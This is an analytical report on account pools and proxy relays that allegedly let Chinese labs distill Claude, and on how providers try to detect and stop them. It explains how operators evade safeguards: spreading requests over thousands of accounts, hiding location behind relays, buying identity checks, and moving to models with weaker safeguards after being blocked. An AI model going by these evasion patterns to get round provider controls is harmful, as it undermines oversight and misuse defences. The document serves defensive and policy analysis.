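A limit of 1,000 requests a day would let all five through. A limit of 100 would catch Zhipu's accounts and Alibaba's at their peak, but it would also catch ordinary programmers, since a developer whose coding agent runs three sessions of 40 steps sends 120 requests. Xiaomi's and Moonshot's accounts would, on average, stay within even a limit of 20 a day, but that limit would make Claude nearly useless for programming.

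These averages may understate how busy each account was. If each of Moonshot's accounts lasted only two of the ten days, about 1,080 were in use at a time, and each carried about 28 of Moonshot's requests a day. The accounts may also have carried other customers' requests, which Anthropic's figure for Moonshot leaves out. Zhipu's accounts may have been much busier than the table shows. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, and if the 273 accounts carried all of them, each handled about 1,100 a day.

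An operator can also respond to a limit by adding accounts. Alibaba's peak traffic would have required 6,000 accounts under a limit of 500 per account, and 30,000 under a limit of 100. The lower limit would have made the campaign much more expensive, but it would not have made the accounts that stayed below it any easier to find.

### The companies' answers and outside confirmation

All of these counts come from Anthropic. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reported that Alibaba had no comment on the June letter.

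The Chinese government has responded at more length, though mainly about distillation itself. On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, three US security agencies, including the FBI, published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.ai) as the companies the advisory named. None immediately responded to AP. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the day after the advisory. The ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

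That defends distillation but does not address whether the companies used fraudulent accounts. 聯合早報's *Anthropic指中國AI公司蒸餾攻擊 敏感資料也送交 北京反駁報告* reports that when asked about Anthropic's own report on 11 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said she was not familiar with the details and that China opposed attempts to smear the country by distorting facts.

The US advisory supports Anthropic's general claim, stating that Chinese AI companies send distillation requests through "multiple pathways" to gain unauthorised access. The agencies may have their own evidence for this, or they may have relied on what the US AI companies told them. Anthropic said in February that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms, but it did not identify the partners or the cases.

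A Chinese investigation could eventually provide better evidence. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites people with knowledge of the matter as saying that China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude. According to Stan, the regulator summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report and questioned staff at those two, but has not decided on a penalty. Stan's outlet had not verified the story. The investigation doesn't confirm Anthropic's allegations, because Anthropic's report prompted it. A finding against either company would be stronger evidence, since the regulator has no obvious reason to help Anthropic.

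No outside party has publicly confirmed the numbers of accounts or exchanges, or that a particular pool served a particular laboratory. The per-account averages therefore depend on the accuracy of Anthropic's attribution, and would change if Anthropic missed some of a pool's accounts or included some that belonged to someone else.

### An address that belongs to the relay

The provider sees the relay's address instead of the customer's, so a customer in Shanghai who connects through a relay in Singapore looks like one of the many people in Singapore who may lawfully use Claude. A single VPN can be enough. Qian mentions that she uses Claude from mainland China through a Singapore server and has not triggered an identity check.

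An IP address can still help reveal a pool if hundreds of accounts use it. But company offices, universities and popular VPNs also put many users behind one address, so banning every account behind a shared address would shut out many honest customers. When the accounts use residential proxies, as Alibaba's first pool allegedly did, the provider may not see a shared address at all.

### Other customers in the same account

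A relay that mixes its customers' requests makes each account's history harder to interpret. Suppose a pool of 20,000 accounts handles a million requests a day, including 100,000 from a laboratory collecting training data. If the relay spreads the requests evenly, each account sends 50 a day, of which about five are the laboratory's. An investigator who reviews one account would find mostly ordinary work, and a rule that flags accounts when more than half of their requests look like distillation would almost never flag any.

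A serious case may take up only a small part of an account's activity. In one case from Anthropic, a reseller relayed messages from more than a dozen customers through an account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used it for about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes the smallpox virus. Anthropic's automated safety filters didn't block the work because the research could help weaken a virus as well as strengthen one. The other customers' messages were unrelated, so the account's overall record would have been a poor guide to what this person was doing.

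A provider can still read a long conversation in full when the relay moves it between accounts, because each request usually carries the conversation so far. But mixing hides the connection between one conversation and the next. If the same customer asks a related question in a new conversation an hour later, it may arrive under another account, among other customers' requests.

### Prompts that look harmless alone

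In February, Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen in distillation campaigns. In it, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many honest users write prompts like this. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear when variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

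The more accounts a campaign uses, the less of this pattern appears in any one of them. If a laboratory sends 40,000 variations through 400 accounts, each account sends 100, and a reviewer might well notice. If it uses 20,000 accounts, each sends only two.

Distillation can also use ordinary prompts. The requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded came from its own customers doing their own work. A provider could read every one and find only normal questions, because the distillation depended on how Moonshot used the answers. Anthropic had more evidence when the laboratories tried to recover Claude's hidden reasoning, which requires unusual requests. Alibaba's campaign was even easier to spot because it added the same fixed instruction to every request, which anyone who knew the wording could search for.

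Other kinds of misuse can be just as hard to detect from a single request. The fake dating apps that Anthropic linked to proxy networks sent Claude about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Their instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed that the apps were deceiving their users or charging them for it.

Knowing who the user is doesn't always show whether the activity is harmful, either. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

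### Accounts of different kinds

Anthropic says that Moonshot's campaign in February used several routes to Claude and that its mix of account types made coordination harder to detect. Normal use differs by account type. Several hundred requests a day would be unusual for an account on free trial credit but normal for a software company's API account, so the provider can't apply one standard to both.

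Variety also limits what a provider learns from catching one account. Suppose an operator buys 50 accounts from each of eight merchants, each selling a different kind. An investigator who works out how one merchant registers accounts can find that merchant's 50 but learns nothing about the other 350. Stolen API keys are especially difficult because the real owner's requests are in the same record, and closing the account cuts off the victim as well as the relay.

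### Each platform sees a part

A pool that uses several platforms spreads the evidence across companies that keep separate records. If an operator uses the same card to open accounts on a cloud platform and on Anthropic's own API, neither company can see both accounts in its own records.

Laboratories also divide work among different companies' models. Anthropic says that Zhipu used another US company's leading model to solve security challenges and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Each company would see only half of this process, and grading answers is a common use of a model. Anthropic could describe both halves, perhaps because the answers Claude graded came from the other model. The dating-app operation similarly used Claude to write as the fake personas and other companies' models to suggest replies for human workers and create images.

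Providers don't store requests sent under zero data retention, like those from the platform for life scientists. Automatic filters can still check each request when it arrives. But if investigators later discover that an account belongs to a pool, they can't read what it sent or look for similar requests from other accounts.

### A very accurate test that is wrong half the time

Even a test that overcame most of these obstacles would produce many false alarms, because pool accounts are probably rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 1 in 1,000 belongs to a pool. A test that catches 99% of pool accounts and flags 0.1% of honest ones would flag 990 pool accounts and 999 honest ones.

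The pools contain 1,000 accounts, and the test catches 990 of them. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 honest accounts, or 0.1%. Of the 1,989 flagged accounts, 990, or 49.8%, belong to a pool. A provider that banned every flagged account would close slightly more honest accounts than pool accounts.

| Share of accounts in pools | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Pool accounts caught, per million | Honest accounts flagged, per million | Chance that a flagged account is in a pool |
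|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 990 | 100 | 91% |

Nobody outside the providers knows which row is closest to reality. The last row shows that a tenfold cut in false alarms makes a flagged account much more likely to be in a pool. Catching the final 1% of pool accounts would raise that chance only from 49.8% to 50.0%.

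A second test could also help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, running it on the 1,989 flagged accounts would leave about 980 pool accounts and one honest one. In practice, different tests tend to make the same mistakes. A consultant who travels often, connects through a VPN and pays with a foreign card may fail both a location test and a payment test for the same innocent reason.

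### The Sybil attack and control of registration

A provider might prefer to stop pools at registration, before it has to judge anyone's behaviour. Computer scientists have studied a general version of this problem, in which one actor poses as many, since Douceur described it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers cooperate without anyone in charge, and he showed that if no central authority certifies identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

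Part of his argument concerns tests of resources. A computer could ask every participant to solve a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computing power, assuming that one machine can't solve many at once. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants, rounded down to a whole number. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same resources for any number of false identities.

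Douceur's central assumption, that there is no authority, does not hold for an AI provider, which decides who gets an account and keeps a record of whom it has admitted. The provider can refuse a phone number or passport it has already seen, which largely prevents reuse within its own records. Account pools are therefore not inevitable in the way that Sybil attacks on an open network are.

Douceur's argument about resources still applies, because most registration checks require something that money can buy. If each check costs k dollars to pass, an operator with B dollars can open B/k accounts. Ignoring other costs, $50,000 would pay for about 192,000 accounts at 26 cents per US phone verification, or 5,000 at $10 per identity verification. The provider can't raise the cost indefinitely because honest customers have to pass the same check, just as Douceur's puzzle has to be easy enough for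 the weakest participant to solve.

People can also reuse an identity document when several companies verify users separately. A cloud platform that doesn't compare its records with Anthropic's can't detect that someone has already used a passport with Anthropic, so one passport could support an account on each platform.

Even if a perfect certifying authority let a provider guarantee one account per person, a relay could rent accounts from thousands of real people like the Indonesian recruits. Each account would belong to a different person, so none of the identities would be false in Douceur's sense. Certification can confirm that an account holder exists without establishing that the holder is the person sending the requests.

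### From watching one client to comparing accounts

Early research on detecting model copying mostly focused on one client at a time. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) introduced a well-known detector for attacks on models that sort images into categories. When a client sends a new image, PRADA measures its distance from the most similar earlier image that the model put in the same category. For an honest client, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time often made artificial images by slightly changing earlier ones, which distorts the curve. PRADA raises an alarm when the distortion is large enough. In the paper's tests, it detected all the earlier attacks without a false alarm.

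An account pool defeats this design. If an attacker needs 10,000 queries and has 1,000 accounts, each account sends ten, and ten distances are too few to show the shape of a curve. PRADA also looks for traces of artificial queries, but requests from real customers, like those Moonshot allegedly forwarded, would not have them.

To find a pool, a provider has to examine accounts together, but it doesn't know which ones to combine. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs and more than 10⁵³ possible groups of ten. Methods that compare accounts therefore need a way to narrow the search, usually by looking for shared behaviour or content.

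One such shortcut is to group accounts that repeatedly take similar actions at about the same time. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that did this and found more than two million malicious accounts on Facebook and Instagram within a month. The method might have worked on DeepSeek's accounts in February, which sent synchronised traffic. It would probably do worse against a relay with thousands of unrelated customers, because each customer sends requests on their own schedule.

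Providers can also look for linked accounts by comparing the content of their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an Anthropic system of the same name that uses a model to summarise conversations and groups the summaries by similarity, so that analysts can see patterns without reading individual conversations. Qian notes that Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, and banned them. She argues that Clio would be much less effective against someone who splits a harmful project into stages and sends each through a different account.

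A laboratory that wants to copy one skill through distillation usually needs thousands of examples of it, so a system that compares all accounts can still detect the repetition, however thinly a relay spreads the requests. Someone planning an attack may need only 20 answers, all on different subjects. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that small, harmless-looking questions can add up to real help with a dangerous task, and it recommends defences that take earlier requests into account. If a pool sends the 20 questions through 20 accounts, a defence that tracks each account separately would not connect them, and one that tracks all accounts together would have to find them among millions of unrelated requests.

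When a provider manages to link accounts, weak evidence becomes much stronger. Suppose some sign, such as a particular style of prompt, appears in 20% of pool accounts and 1% of honest ones. If 1 account in 1,000 is in a pool, an account with this sign has only about a 2% chance of being in one. But suppose the provider has linked 100 accounts through their payments. If they were honest and unrelated, about one would show the sign, and the chance of 20 or more showing it would be less than one in a billion billion.

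That calculation depends on honest accounts being unrelated, but they are often linked. A university might pay for 100 students who all have the same assignment and send Claude nearly identical prompts on the same evening. Their accounts would share a payer, timing and content, just like accounts in a pool. To tell the two apart, the provider needs evidence that a class of students would not also produce.

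## How providers find account pools and what the measures cost

To find account pools, providers look for combinations of signs that honest customers rarely show together. A hundred students with the same assignment may share a payer and send nearly identical prompts on the same evening. But they are unlikely to keep working through every night for a month, or to move half their requests to a new model the day after its release.

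### The published signals

Anthropic's February 2026 statement mentions coordinated timing, shared payment methods and repeated prompt structures. According to the statement, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Many programmers try a new model quickly, but supposedly unrelated accounts that all switch together probably have one operator.

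After linking accounts, a provider still has to work out who is behind them. To identify the laboratories, Anthropic compared network addresses, servers and metadata (technical details that accompany a request). It says this evidence led to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's published product plans. Anthropic did not publish the metadata, so outsiders can't judge how strong these matches are.

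The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI added to the list in their joint advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises the advisory's indicators, which include round-the-clock use without human pauses, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, unusual ratios of subscription use to API use, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds frequent switching between models and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

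Each of these signs can also come from an honest customer.

| Signal | Why a pool produces it | Who else may show it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated timing | One relay or program controls many accounts | A class before a deadline |
| Shared payment method | Someone pays for accounts in batches | A company paying for its staff |
| Shared addresses or servers | The accounts connect through the same relay | People in one office or on one VPN |
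| Repeated prompt structure | A laboratory wants many examples of one skill | An app that adds fixed instructions to every request |
| No idle hours | Many customers or a program share the account | A firm that runs automated jobs overnight |
| Full use from the first day | The operator has customers waiting | A developer moving from another provider |

Publishing detection signals helps other providers, but it also tells pool operators what to avoid. Avoiding the signals still costs operators money, because an account left idle for eight hours a day to look human earns a third less than one used around the clock.

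### Grouping six accounts

In an invented example of how grouping works, six accounts are registered to six unrelated people in different cities. Each sends 60 requests a day over six hours, which is normal for a programmer.

| Account | Payment card | Login server | Prompt template | Active hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | P | X | 00:00–06:00 |
| B | 1 | Q | X | 06:00–12:00 |
| C | 2 | Q | X | 12:00–18:00 |
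| D | 2 | R | X | 18:00–24:00 |
| E | 3 | Q | Y | 06:00–12:00 |
| F | 4 | S | X | 12:00–18:00 |

Suppose the provider links two accounts when they share at least two of the first three traits. A and B share a card and a template, B and C share a server and the same template, and C and D share a different card and the same template. These links join A, B, C and D into one group, even though A and D have only the template in common. E shares only a server with B and C, and F shares only the template, so both stay outside the group.

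None of the four accounts has unusual hours or volume on its own, but together they run through the same template 24 hours a day. They also share two payment cards, which is odd for four strangers.

If one shared trait were enough to link accounts, E and F would join the group too. But E may only use the same VPN as B and C, and F may have copied a popular template from a website.

Even two shared traits can be a coincidence if both are common. If two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the same server and an independent 1 in 500 chance of using the same template, both will match in 1 of every 500,000 pairs. With a million accounts, the average account would then match two others by chance. The link between B and C is therefore weak, and without it the group splits into two pairs that each work 12 hours a day. A shared card is much better evidence. If only one in a million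 pairs of unrelated accounts shares a card, about 1,000 of the 500 billion possible pairs will match on both card and template by chance.

Accounts can be linked for innocent reasons. A firm with offices in four time zones could produce the same table, but it would normally have registered as a firm. Here the shared cards are inconsistent with what the account holders said about themselves, so the provider has good reason to ask them for an explanation or proof of identity.

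### What the three agencies claim and recommend

The NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The routes they describe include proxy services, direct API access, cloud platforms and aggregators. They also say the companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

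The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this. SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns, so the advisory doesn't show that Beijing ran them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

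Some of the agencies' evidence clearly comes from the providers. SecureWorld reports that the agencies cite industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts, and their claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours matches one made by Anthropic. But the agencies also accuse StepFun, which Anthropic's two public statements don't mention, and list the GPT, Gemini and Grok models that each accused company allegedly targeted. They probably also had information from other providers, their own sources, or both.

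At least one detail in the advisory can't be right. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025. This may be a mistake in the dates and doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's lists for exact dates.

Johnson (2026) notes in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* that artists, authors and media organisations are suing US AI companies for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission. The lawsuits make the companies less sympathetic victims, but they don't affect whether the accounts were fraudulent.

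The agencies recommend three immediate actions: detecting suspicious prompts, accounts and networks; subtly altering answers to suspected distillers; and comparing evidence across providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. They also recommend stronger identity verification. Anthropic already used several of these measures, and most of the evidence on how well they work comes from its experience.

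### Banning an organisation instead of an account

Anthropic acts against whole organisations where it can, so it banned both the throwaway accounts behind the fake dating apps and the accounts held directly by the operator's employees. If it had judged each account only by that account's behaviour, it might have missed the employees, who could then have kept building the apps with Claude.

The evidence that bans have a lasting effect is mixed. Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, and the operator of the biology platform was back within days. Anthropic hasn't published any campaign's volume before and after a ban, which would show whether the bans reduced it.

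Banning accounts in groups also changes how mistakes affect honest customers. Suppose a provider bans 100 groups of 200 accounts and is wrong about two of the groups. It closes 400 honest accounts, the same number as if it had judged all 20,000 accounts separately with the same 2% error rate. But the group bans may cut off two whole companies at once, leaving no colleague with a working account to lend.

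A provider can reply that it should make fewer mistakes about groups, because 200 accounts offer much more evidence than one. It can also contact a suspected group before banning it. A warning does little harm if the group is a real company, but it gives a proxy operator time to move customers elsewhere. A reasonable compromise might be to limit the group's use while waiting for its answer.

### Classifiers that judge each request

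A classifier is a program, often a model, that sorts requests into categories such as probable distillation and ordinary use. Because it sorts requests by content, it can work no matter how many accounts a pool has. It works less well when distillation uses ordinary content, such as the questions Moonshot allegedly forwarded from its own customers.

Anthropic has built classifiers to detect distillation and strengthened them when it launched Fable 5. When it is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It has not published how many requests the classifiers catch or how often they are wrong.

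Anthropic's case studies provide some evidence that blocking by content works. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards degraded the results. A bird flu researcher in an unsupported region used only two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic attributes this to the biological safety classifiers on its stronger models and estimates that the weaker models gave limited help.

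Zhipu's employees responded by switching to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The safeguards protected Fable, but they also pushed some of the campaign to a competitor.

A high rejection rate can also be misleading. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests to find ways of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's defences stopped the vast majority, but some requests succeeded, and the laboratory then used those methods in a larger campaign. Even a defence that stopped 99.9% of the tests would have let about 12 through.

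Classifiers may also block legitimate work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, explains in its *Issue Brief* on adversarial distillation (2026) that developers sometimes authorise distillation, for example to make a smaller model or one specialised in life sciences. A classifier can't determine from the request alone whether the customer has permission. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in biology, where the same question may come from someone developing a medicine or a poison.

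It proposes combining classifiers with programmes that give trusted users wider access, and keeping enough data to recognise misuse. This would help legitimate laboratories that can prove their identity. It would also reduce privacy, because a provider that has to keep these records can't offer the same customers zero data retention.

### Hidden markers in Claude Code

A relay hides the customer's location from the provider, but not from software on the customer's own computer. Anthropic used this for a time in Claude Code, its coding agent. A Reddit user discovered the practice by examining the program, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*.

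According to the Reddit user, if a customer had set up a proxy, Claude Code versions from 2.1.91 (released on 2 April 2026) onwards checked whether the computer used a Chinese time zone and whether the proxy's address belonged to a Chinese domain or AI laboratory. Claude Code recorded the result by slightly changing the date format and the shape of an apostrophe in a line giving the date, which it sent to the model with each request. A customer wouldn't notice the changes, but Anthropic could read them even after the request had passed through a relay.

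Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed the feature on X, calling it "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections, had meant for a while to take the feature down, and would fully remove it in the next day's release. He didn't say how many relays or accounts it had helped find, so there is no public evidence of its effect.

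Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. The release notes for version 2.1.91 didn't mention the check, and its code was disguised. Claude Code can read files and run commands, so users have to trust that it does only what they expect. The Reddit user called the covert transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust" and added that skilled attackers could easily bypass the check. If so, the check would have caught mainly careless operators and ordinary customers.

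The developer Vincent Schmalbach agreed with the Reddit user about the mechanism but thought the accusations went too far. He called the mechanism "covert route fingerprinting" and did not consider it proven spyware, though he thought Anthropic owed its users an explanation. His description fits the reported facts better, because the markers carried only a few details about time zone and routing, not files or code.

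A provider can reasonably keep some of its detection methods secret, because operators would adapt to a published list. But it could tell customers that its software reports network settings to detect resale, without explaining how. Such a notice would have given operators a hint, but honest users would have known what kind of data left their computers.

### Identity verification

Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some Claude users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie, which the company Persona checks. Qian describes Claude as the first major consumer AI platform with identity checks this strict. Anthropic can require the check when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. In February, it had announced stricter verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programmes, which it said people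 most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic hasn't published how many people it has checked, how many failed or whether traffic from relays fell. Sellers charge about $10 to get an account through the check, which is the clearest sign that it has an effect, because nobody would pay if it were meaningless. But the check is selective, as Qian's access from mainland China shows.

Qian argues that identity checks create a market in identities. Each new control makes access more expensive, so anyone who can supply it more cheaply can profit. China's internet censorship made VPNs a thriving business in the same way. To pass identity checks, suppliers use AI-generated documents or deepfake video, or pay real people to complete the process.

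Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba described nearly 25,000 accounts. If each had needed a different person to pass an identity check, at $10 per check, the identities would have cost about $250,000, or less than one cent per exchange. A large company could easily afford that. But up to 25,000 people would have given their faces and documents to strangers, perhaps paid a dollar each.

Despite this argument, the checks can still make an account with a short life or a small allowance unprofitable, and brokers may struggle to find thousands of willing people quickly. Qian's warning that criminals can reuse the recruits' faces and documents is harder to answer, because neither the provider nor the relay suffers the harm. A provider that counts only the accounts it has blocked will overlook this harm.

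The quality of the checks also matters. A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million* (2026) describes a brokerage firm that relied on outside companies to verify its customers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, found that the firm had approved more than 120,000 accounts without a reasonable basis for believing it knew who the customers were. More than 50 people had submitted a photo of a landscape instead of an ID. The firm also missed dozens of foreign nationals who opened accounts from the same network address or device. The firm accepted the fine without admitting or denying the findings.

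The case shows that an identity check can fail even in an industry where regulators require it, and that a provider still has to compare accounts with one another after customers pass it. It doesn't show that Persona's checks are weak.

Verification also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Someone without an accepted photo ID can't pass, even in a country where Anthropic sells Claude. Travellers and people who use a VPN for privacy may be more likely to face a check, because their connections look unusual. A provider could offer these users another way to qualify, such as confirmation from an employer or university, or let them keep a smaller allowance without a check. Proxy operators would use these alternatives too, so the provider would need to limit them.

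Customers who have identity documents may not want to link their legal identity to private conversations or send a copy of their passport to another company. The provider can reduce the risk by receiving only the result of the check and having the documents deleted soon afterwards, but customers still have to trust both companies to do this.

### Credentials that are harder to copy

Okta recommends that AI providers require a passkey at registration. A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces a password, and the user normally unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Okta argues that passkeys tied to a physical device would make mass registration by bots too expensive, because bots can't produce or share them in bulk. Okta concedes that a passkey won't stop a determined person from creating an account.

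As evidence, Okta reports that it has not yet seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud campaigns it tracks. But fraudsters have no reason to use passkeys while they can register without them, so this doesn't show what would happen if providers required them. Okta also sells the technology. Its argument assumes that passkeys are tied to a physical device, but people can store some in software and copy them between devices.

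Compulsory passkeys would inconvenience some honest customers, such as those who have old devices or share a computer. Okta thinks providers should accept this to prevent fraud. For a company that relies on new sign-ups, the decision depends on how many customers would give up at registration, and Okta gives no figure for that.

An ordinary API key works until someone cancels it, so criminals were able to use one victim's stolen key for about three weeks. Okta also recommends replacing such keys with access tokens (temporary passes, not fragments of text) that soon expire. Software gets a token by exchanging a client ID and a secret for it. If the token lasts an hour, a thief who copies it has at most an hour to use it.

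Short-lived tokens protect customers from some thefts but do little against the other accounts in a pool. A thief who steals the secret used to request tokens can keep getting new ones until the owner notices. An operator who opened an account, or bought it with all its login details, can renew its tokens like any other customer.

### Worse answers without notice

An operator whose account is closed knows to move to another one. The agencies recommend avoiding this warning by letting a suspected distiller continue but making the answers less useful for training. Help Net Security lists several ways to do this: limiting the depth of the reasoning, giving correct information through a different line of reasoning, making the style inconsistent, or sending requests to a weaker model without telling the customer.

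The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a system's output so that the output reveals less about what produced it. More noise increases protection but makes answers less accurate, so Help Net Security describes it as a measure to combine with usage limits and monitoring.

No published evidence shows that altered answers have made a rival's model worse. According to ITmedia's *「中国AIがClaudeやGPTから数十億トークン抽出」 米当局が暴いた「知識蒸留」の実態*, US agencies found that Chinese companies had quality-control systems to detect answers a provider had deliberately degraded. A laboratory that detects the change can discard the answers and move to another account, though it will have lost time and money.

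Wu and colleagues' tests of relays suggest how hard this might be to detect, because a provider that secretly uses a weaker model does what a dishonest relay does. Their test caught complete substitution but often missed partial substitution. A provider could therefore hide small changes fairly easily, but the laboratory would still get mostly good training data.

The Next Web raises the main objection, that every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers with no way to know. If pools are rare, false alarms will be common. A customer who wrongly loses an account can complain or go to a competitor, but one who unknowingly gets worse answers keeps paying full price and may act on bad advice.

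SecureWorld adds that because the advisory made the practice public, any company with heavy usage may now wonder whether it is getting the model it pays for. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. But a provider has to recognise these people first, and their large batches of similar questions can look much like distillation.

Some of the recommended changes do less harm than others. A correct answer with different reasoning still serves a customer who only wants the answer, while a weaker model may get the answer wrong. A provider could also use the weaker model only after confirming distillation. That would protect most honest account holders, but not the ordinary customers of a relay that mixes their requests with a laboratory's. Those customers would get the same degraded answers as the laboratory and would probably blame the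 relay.

Anthropic has also made a change that applies to all users, not only those it suspects. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Honest developers lose some detail too, but they don't have to wonder whether Anthropic has singled them out. Anthropic gives no measurement of how much this has slowed distillation.

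Altered answers are also a narrow tool, since they are meant to spoil training data and do not help identify a fraudster or return a stolen key to its owner. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that efforts against distillation should focus on measures that also counter other threats, such as monitoring for misuse and sharing information about attackers. By that standard, linking accounts is a better use of effort than degrading answers, because the same links can expose a laboratory, a fraud ring and the merchant who supplies both.

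## What clouds, hosts, payment firms and governments can do

A relay relies on companies other than the AI provider. Its operator rents servers, may put a content delivery network in front of them, usually runs published software, finds customers on marketplaces and collects their money through a payment service. Each of these companies can see something the provider can't, and each could stop dealing with the relay. Most have little reason to look for it, because the relay pays its bills and the terms it breaks are another company's.

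| Outside party | What it can see | What it could stop | Where the relay could go instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | The account holder, the card and the use of credit | Free credit and access to the model | Another cloud, or the provider's own API |
| Hosting company | Who rents the server, and which addresses it exchanges data with | The server | Another host |
| Content delivery network | The server's real address and the visitors' addresses | The shield in front of the server | A rival network, or no shield |
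| Code-hosting site | Who publishes the relay software | The main download and its updates | Another site, or existing copies |
| Marketplace or messaging app | Sellers and their advertisements | The advertisements | Another app, or the relay's own website |
| Payment service | The payer, the recipient and the amount | Transfers to the operator | Another service, or cryptocurrency |
| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers of its coin, but not the names behind most wallets | Coins in a particular wallet | A new wallet, or another currency |

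### Clouds, hosts, software and shops

Cloud platforms have more reason to act than hosts, payment firms or governments, because a relay that runs on free credit is spending the platforms' money. Okta notes that Google requires a payment card before it gives new customers credit, but account merchants already have a supply of cards. Platforms could also release credit gradually. If Amazon spread $200 over ten months, a relay charging 5–15% of the official price would collect $1 to $3 from each account in the first month, and would have to keep the account open for all ten months to use the rest. Legitimate new customers would get the same total, but a startup that wanted to test a large application quickly would have to pay for part of the test.

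Hosting companies are easier to replace. The largest host in Team Cymru's scan had only about 11% of the relays, so removing all of them would leave nearly 90% running. The relays' addresses are more useful as evidence than for takedowns. Markovic reports that Team Cymru gave the addresses it found to the affected AI providers, which can look for every account that connects from them, even if the host does nothing. This works only when the relay connects to the provider directly, not through a residential proxy or a second relay.

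A code-hosting site would struggle to withdraw software that has already spread. According to Markovic, developers have made more than 8,000 copies on GitHub of the most common relay program, and its Telegram channel has nearly 7,000 subscribers. Removing the original would mainly slow updates, which operators need when a provider changes its detection methods. GitHub would also have to decide whether the program breaks its rules, since it has some lawful uses, such as dividing a company's bill among its staff.

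Marketplaces could remove advertisements, but Qian says access to Claude has thrived on Taobao since 2025 despite supposed censorship by the platform and the government. Taobao belongs to Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, so Anthropic can hardly rely on its help. Sellers who lost their Taobao pages could still use Telegram.

### What happened when Okta complained

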